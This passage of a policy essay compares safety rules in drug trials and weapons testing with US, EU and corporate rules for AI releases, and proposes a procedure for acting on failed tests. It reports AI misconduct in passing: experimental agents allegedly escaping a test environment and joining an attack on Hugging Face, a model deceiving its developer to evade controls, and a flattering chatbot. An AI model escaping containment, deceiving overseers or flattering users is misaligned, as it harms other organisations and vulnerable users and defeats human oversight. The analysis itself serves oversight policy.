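The solution is a stopping boundary, a rule that fixes in advance how large a difference must be to stop the trial each time the board looks at the results. Suppose equal numbers of patients take the drug and a placebo, the trial continues until 400 of them have died, and the board looks after every 80 deaths. The table compares an ordinary 5 percent test with Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's widely used boundary, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5 percent.

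| Deaths so far | Smallest imbalance that passes an ordinary test | Smallest imbalance that crosses the boundary | Significance level at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 49 to 31 | 61 to 19 | 0.0005% |
| 160 | 93 to 67 | 101 to 59 | 0.13% |
| 240 | 136 to 104 | 141 to 99 | 0.8% |
| 320 | 178 to 142 | 181 to 139 | 2.3% |
| 400 | 220 to 180 | 221 to 179 | 4.1% |

In this example, the boundary requires the same gap of 42 deaths at every look. That gap is very large after 80 deaths but modest after 400. The final test is only slightly stricter than usual, so the early looks barely reduce the trial's ability to detect a real effect.

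A monitoring board may require less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit, because stopping early for benefit can mean approving a drug on thin evidence, while continuing after signs of harm endangers patients.

### Torcetrapib

Pfizer spent about $800 million developing torcetrapib, which it hoped would prevent heart attacks by raising HDL, often called good cholesterol. In a trial of 15,067 people at high risk of heart disease, half took torcetrapib with atorvastatin, an established cholesterol drug, and half took atorvastatin alone. Under the monitoring board's rule, the trial was to stop if the difference in deaths from any cause between the groups passed the 1 percent significance level.

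On Thursday, November 30, 2006, Pfizer's chief executive, Jeffrey Kindler, told investors that torcetrapib could be one of the most important drugs of its generation. That Saturday, the trial's monitoring board told the company that 82 patients taking torcetrapib had died, compared with 51 taking atorvastatin alone. A simple calculation shows that, with 133 deaths in total, a gap of 31 is the smallest that would be statistically significant at the 1 percent level. Pfizer stopped the trial that day and ended the drug's development. Its shares fell by about a tenth on Monday. The final count, published by Barter and colleagues (2007), was 93 deaths on torcetrapib and 59 on atorvastatin alone.

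The board could recommend stopping the trial but had no legal power to stop it, and Pfizer had more money at stake than many of the managers who overrode bad results. But the rule had already set how much evidence was enough to stop, and because it was based on deaths from any cause, there was little to reclassify. The torcetrapib and comparison groups both took the same established drug, so Pfizer could not attribute the difference in deaths to a protective effect of a different drug, as Merck had with naproxen. Continuing would also have meant giving patients a drug that the trial's own monitors believed was killing people.

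A monitoring board has less to guide it when nobody planned for the harm. In late 1999, the board for Merck's VIGOR trial saw more heart problems and deaths among patients on Vioxx. It had to decide for itself how to treat the unexpected result, and it let the trial finish.

Stopping boundaries can also bias results. A trial that stops early for benefit tends to exaggerate the benefit, because results that are favorable by chance make it more likely to cross the boundary. Bassler and colleagues (2010) compared 91 such trials with 424 others on the same questions and found markedly larger effects in those that had stopped early. A company can also revisit a decision to stop, as Biogen did with aducanumab.

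Monitoring boards normally work in private, but publicity can strengthen them too. In March 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its COVID-19 vaccine was 79 percent effective in an American trial. The trial's monitoring board objected that the company had used outdated results, and a US government institute made the objection public within a day. Two days later, AstraZeneca published an updated figure of 76 percent.

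### Formal power and actual influence

The torcetrapib board stopped a major product within a day without a veto, while the FDA, which had one, approved eteplirsen over its reviewers' objections. The two cases are not entirely comparable, because a difference in deaths is easier to interpret than a trace of dystrophin, and Pfizer had not yet begun selling its drug. Still, a veto only determines who decides, and if that person can also choose the standard after seeing the results, as Woodcock and Marks largely could, the scientists below them can only advise.

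A rule fixed in advance reduces that freedom, but only for outcomes the rule-makers anticipated. Independence helps testers find faults and report them candidly, as DOT&E has often done. It is also the easiest protection to weaken without repealing anything, because officials can cut the testers' staff or send projects through a route the testers don't oversee. Publicity makes such changes harder. Anyone could read the low success rates in DOT&E's public reports, but even some congressional staff could not tell from the blacked-out F-35 report what the Pentagon had overridden.

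## What would make evaluations binding on AI releases

No American agency can block an AI model the way the FDA can block a new drug. *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) reports that President Trump signed an agreement in September 2026 that lists voluntary steps for AI companies and largely lets them police themselves. Some states and the European Union have passed laws, and OpenAI accepted outside conditions when it restructured.

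### What binds AI companies now

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. Its main duties apply to companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), these companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time they release a model, they must also publish a summary of their tests for catastrophic risk and the results. The law has no clause that blocks a release after a bad result, so a failed test stops a release only if the company's own framework requires that.

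SB 53 rewards companies for promising little. Suppose one company promises to withhold any model that fails a certain test, and another promises only to consider the result. If both release a model that failed, only the first has broken the law. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Fortune that the law requires little more than that companies "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. It gave reasons other than legal risk, but by then breaking the promise could have exposed it to penalties.

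A company can also change its framework, and it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. It could apparently relax a rule, release a model, and explain the change a few weeks later. The law also covers only catastrophic risks, meaning a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The flattering version of ChatGPT would probably fall outside the law even if it harmed many users, because each case would be a separate incident.

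New York came closer to a binding rule. The legislature's first version of the RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025) would have barred a large developer from deploying a model if that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The attorney general could have asked a court to enforce the ban and sought penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Developers would also have had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

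The governor negotiated changes with lawmakers, and the final version, signed in March 2026, dropped the ban and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. The amended law, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), takes effect on January 1, 2027. It forbids large developers to operate a model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, with a fine of $1,000 a day for violations. The statement covers matters such as the company's addresses and owners, and the law has no binding rule about test results.

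The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A company can show that it complies by following a code of practice published in July 2025. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter promise to go ahead with a model only if they find the remaining risk acceptable, and they must explain that judgment to the European Commission's AI Office. Each company still judges its own model, using criteria it wrote. But since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand fixes, restrict or recall a model, and impose large fines.

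In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose OpenAI's plan to turn its business into a for-profit corporation controlled by its nonprofit parent. In exchange, OpenAI kept a Safety and Security Committee on the nonprofit's board. According to Delaware News (2025), the committee can halt a release "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit" it, so it could stop a model like GPT-5.3-Codex even if OpenAI had read its own framework correctly. When the company's directors decide safety questions, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. According to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, the attorneys general can go to court over disputes about these conditions.

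| Rule | Does a failed test block release? | Who can lift the block? | What must the company disclose? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Only if the company's framework requires it | The company, under its own rules | Summary of results by release | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Only if the company's framework requires it | The company, under its own rules | Summary of results by release | $1 million, then $3 million |
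| EU AI Act and code | Yes, if the company finds the risk unacceptable | The company, but the Commission can restrict or recall the model | Report to the AI Office | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| OpenAI's safety committee | Only if the committee decides to halt it | The committee | No known duty to publish its decisions | None fixed, but the states can go to court |

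The committee has the strongest power in the table to stop a release in advance, but no duty to use it. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and a director could cite that to support either a delay or an early launch. The nonprofit also owns about a quarter of the company, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), so it gains when the company does well. Even so, the coalition Not for Private Gain, which had opposed the restructuring, wrote in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the result was "a substantial improvement" on the original plan.

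### Suing over ignored warnings

Even if no rule blocks a dangerous decision beforehand, a court may still punish it afterward. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of experimental agents took part over about two and a half days. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped the test environment and were misusing other organizations' resources. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days later.

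The decision at issue was whether to keep testing. If OpenAI ignored the signs, it overrode a negative result about its containment, but if it missed them, it needed better monitoring. The state has not yet proved that OpenAI did either.

OpenAI believes its customer safeguards would have prevented the attack, but California alleges that the company deliberately leaves them out during research. Some tests require leaving them out, but a model with fewer safeguards needs a more secure test environment.

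California brought the case under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The attack may not even have been a "critical safety incident", which SB 53 requires companies to report within 15 days. Most kinds of incident in that definition require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The definition also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happened outside a test designed to provoke it.

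Liability gives a company more to lose from a harmful release, an incentive that a manager insulated from the consequences lacks. But a company can't pay out more than it has. If a company worth $500 billion causes $5 trillion in damage, it bears at most a tenth of the harm, so it may take risks that would be unacceptable if it had to pay for all the damage. Insurance may not cover the rest. Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic AI incident might do more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover, according to Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*.

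CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026) reports that four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business on November 12 to block their development of AI models. The groups rely heavily on the companies' own warnings, such as Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly". If courts treat such warnings as admissions, executives may stop giving them. The groups may struggle to get their case heard, because private plaintiffs under the law they are using generally have to show that they lost money or property. A judge who wanted to stop only the dangerous models would also have no agreed threshold for identifying them.

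In September 2026, several AI company leaders publicly supported slowing development. Chatbot subscribers then sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that this amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for talks about safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

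A company can adopt a strict threshold by itself without much antitrust risk. The risk arises when rivals agree to withhold products, even for a good reason. A law that set the same threshold for everyone would largely avoid this problem, because the companies would not need an agreement.

### Protecting employees who report a failed test

Courts and regulators can act on a failed test only if they know about it. SB 53 forbids AI developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the state attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers. If an employee shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

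Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who filed each report, and share the reports with directors and senior officers at least every three months. If a report accuses a director or officer of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share it with that person. The deputy minister responsible for Phoenix might have learned through a channel like this what the three executives left out.

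These protections cover only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who happens to find a hidden test result may not qualify, and a tester who thinks a chatbot is flattering vulnerable people may not either. An older California law protects employees more broadly when they report a violation of the law, but releasing a model after a failed test is often legal.

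Employees may also have too much to lose by speaking out. The New York City Council is considering giving whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay. A 20 percent share of a $1 million fine would be $200,000, which may be less than an employee's unsold stock is worth. The insiders who warned the council about AI companies in October 2026 had all left their employers, which included Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI (Chen, 2026, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*).

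### A procedure for a failed test

The arrangements that worked best in drug trials, weapons testing and spaceflight can be combined into a procedure for AI releases:

1. Before the test, the company registers the test, the threshold and the scoring rules with an outside body.
2. Testers who do not report to the head of the product run the test and send the result directly to the people who decide.
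3. The company may not release the model if it fails or if the test is unfinished.
4. One named person may lift the block, and must sign a statement of the result and the reasons for going ahead.
5. The company publishes the result and any override.
6. A repaired model must pass a new test, and the company must report every attempt.
7. A company that releases a blocked model pays more than it could expect to gain.

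Suppose a company plans to launch a chatbot on June 1. In March, it registers a test in which outside experts will make 1,000 attempts to get dangerous help with biology. The chatbot passes if it gives such help fewer than 10 times. In early May, the chatbot gives such help 14 times.

The head of the product objects that six of the 14 answers contained only textbook material. Removing them would leave eight, and the chatbot would pass. The objection might be correct, so the company shouldn't dismiss it. Under the scoring rules written in March, two outside biologists review disputed answers without knowing how many the company needs to remove. They clear three of the six, so 11 remain and the chatbot still fails.

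The chief executive wants to launch anyway, but only the chair of the board's safety committee can lift the block. The chair refuses a general release. However, 40 research hospitals need the model for urgent work and can supervise its use, so the chair signs an override that covers only them and expires after 60 days. The company publishes the result and the override two days later. It leaves out the prompts that worked and gives them to the regulator.

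Engineers then improve the chatbot's filters, and the testers write 1,000 new prompts, because the engineers could have trained the filters on the old ones. The rules allow only one retest for each substantial repair, because repeated retests would make it easier for a poor repair to pass by luck. If the chatbot still gave dangerous help 1.2 percent of the time, it would have about a 24 percent chance of passing one test. If the company could take four tests and count only the best, the chance would be about two in three. In this case the repair is good, the chatbot gives dangerous help three times, and the company launches it on June 22.

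If the company had ignored the block and launched on June 1, it might have earned an extra $100 million. With a one in four chance of getting caught, the penalty would have to exceed $400 million for the expected loss to outweigh that gain. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is far below that. The EU's maximum would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue.

In August, the company wants to let the chatbot order laboratory supplies. The June result doesn't cover what the chatbot would do with that ability, so the company has to test again. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes attaching an expiry date and an exact description of the system to each piece of evidence, so that a change to the system invalidates only the evidence it affects. R-BED also requires a named authority and never counts an unresolved question as proof of safety. Nobody has tested whether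 either R-BED or the full set of seven steps improves decisions.

To prevent harm during testing, like the attack on Hugging Face, the company would also have to check its test environment before running a powerful model there without safeguards. Red teamers would try to break out of the environment, and if they succeeded, the company would postpone the experiment.

### Licenses, audits and safety cases

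Someone outside the company has to check that the company follows the procedure. Under a licensing system, a government agency would have to approve each model before release. The New York City Council is considering a local version, in which a third party would have to approve AI systems used in the city. Of the three approaches, only licensing by itself blocks a release until an outsider approves it.

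An agency could do this well only if it had staff who understood the tests and could work quickly. The FDA aims to complete a standard review of a new drug in about ten months, by which time an AI company may have replaced its model several times. Governments are only beginning to hire such staff. New York's AI oversight office announced its first full-time employee in September 2026, a little over three months before the RAISE Act takes effect (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

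Outside audits need fewer government staff. California lawmakers considered requiring them in earlier proposals but left them out of SB 53, according to the law firm Steptoe. In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require them, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. The auditor's pay may not depend on the findings, and the developer must publish a summary within 30 days, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

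These terms would have prevented some of the problems with the S.i. Systems review of Phoenix, where the executives under review helped write the questions. But the company still chooses and pays its auditor, who may want to be hired again. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would have the government license and oversee the auditors, according to DLA Piper (2026). Timing is the greater weakness. If an annual audit in December revealed that a company had ignored a failed test in March, millions of people could have been using the model for months by then. And if the company's framework let it ignore the test, the auditor might find nothing wrong.

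A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer sets out its claims, the evidence for each, and the assumptions behind them. For example, it might argue that its chatbot cannot help a novice build a weapon because the filters block nearly all dangerous answers and staff catch people who keep trying. A reviewer can then challenge each part, and the burden of proof is on the developer.

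At the New York hearing, Morgan Dwyer, who runs policy development at OpenAI, said companies should not train a model without an "extremely strong case" that they can keep it under human control. That is close to requiring a safety case before training, which would be stricter than any of the laws above.

But people who are paid to argue that a product is safe will usually find an argument. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had been completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found the safety case full of errors and blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. A safety case therefore needs a skeptical reviewer with the authority to reject it.

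The three approaches work better together. An agency could require a license only for models that reach a dangerous capability threshold, and decide whether to grant it by reviewing the developer's safety case. Auditors could check the tests behind the safety case, as well as companies' claims that their other models fall below the threshold. That would leave the agency with perhaps a few dozen decisions a year. The agency would still need enough experts to recognize a bad argument, and auditors would have to do their checks before each release as well as once a year.

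### Objections to binding rules

Companies might respond to binding tests by testing less. Suppose a company thinks a model has a 30 percent chance of failing an optional test, and a failure would cost $100 million in delays. Running the test has an expected cost of $30 million, while skipping it costs nothing. The risk of a lawsuit like New Mexico's against Meta makes skipping the test even more attractive. A company could also choose an easy test or tell its testers not to try hard.

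The third step in the procedure removes much of this incentive, because a company that skips a required test may not release the model. Outsiders can choose the tests and decide how much effort goes into them. But no list of required tests will cover everything, and companies should still want to look for unexpected problems. The law could help by preventing plaintiffs from using results as evidence of wrongdoing when a company reports them promptly and acts on them. It should not protect a decision to release the model despite bad results.

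Binding tests will also delay some safe products. In the earlier example of 1,000 products, 170 failed the test, and 90 of those were safe. If a delay for repairs removes a fifth of a product's benefit, delaying the 90 safe products loses as much benefit as cancelling 18 of them. The 80 unsafe products would have done harm equal to the benefits of 400 products. The delays are clearly worthwhile on those figures, which assume that each unsafe product does five times as much harm as good. If an unsafe product did only a tenth as much harm as good, it would be better to release all 170 immediately. Binding tests therefore make most sense for severe harms, and an advisory score is probably enough for minor ones, such as a chatbot sometimes being rude.

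A threshold can become obsolete within months, as OpenAI and Anthropic have found when models saturated their tests. A law that named a particular test would make this problem worse, because legislatures are slow to amend laws. A better law would set the procedure and let an expert body update the tests on a schedule. Changes that relax a threshold should apply only to models that nobody has tested yet. Otherwise, a company could ask for a new threshold whenever a model failed the old one. If someone discovered a new danger, a stricter threshold could apply immediately.

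A company that obeys a binding rule may lose ground to rivals that don't have to, as Anthropic argued when it dropped its promise to pause. This objection is weaker against a law that covers every company selling in a large market, as the EU's does, because the company's main rivals are bound too. Developers who release models elsewhere, or publish them for anyone to download, may still escape the law. How much that matters depends on how far behind they are. If the nearest one is six months behind, a delay like Astra's four weeks would use up about 15 percent of the lead. If it is three weeks behind, the delay would use up the whole lead, and the government would have to decide whether preventing the harm was worth losing it.

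Regulators may also come to serve the companies they regulate. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI has endorsed the shared approach of California, New York and Illinois as the basis for a national standard. These rules leave nearly every release decision to the developer, so OpenAI has little reason to oppose them, though it may simply prefer one set of rules to fifty. New York removed its ban on unreasonably dangerous releases before the ban took effect.

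Capture is harder if more than one body can act. New York's attorney general announced a separate AI enforcement unit in November 2026 (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026), so the oversight office will not be the only one watching. The oversight office will charge large developers for its running costs, which protects it from budget cuts like those at the Pentagon's testing office. Companies should have no say over how much they pay or what they get for it, because the FDA's fees came with review deadlines that may have led to worse decisions. Publishing every override would also help, since a regulator that repeatedly approved failed models would have to do so publicly.
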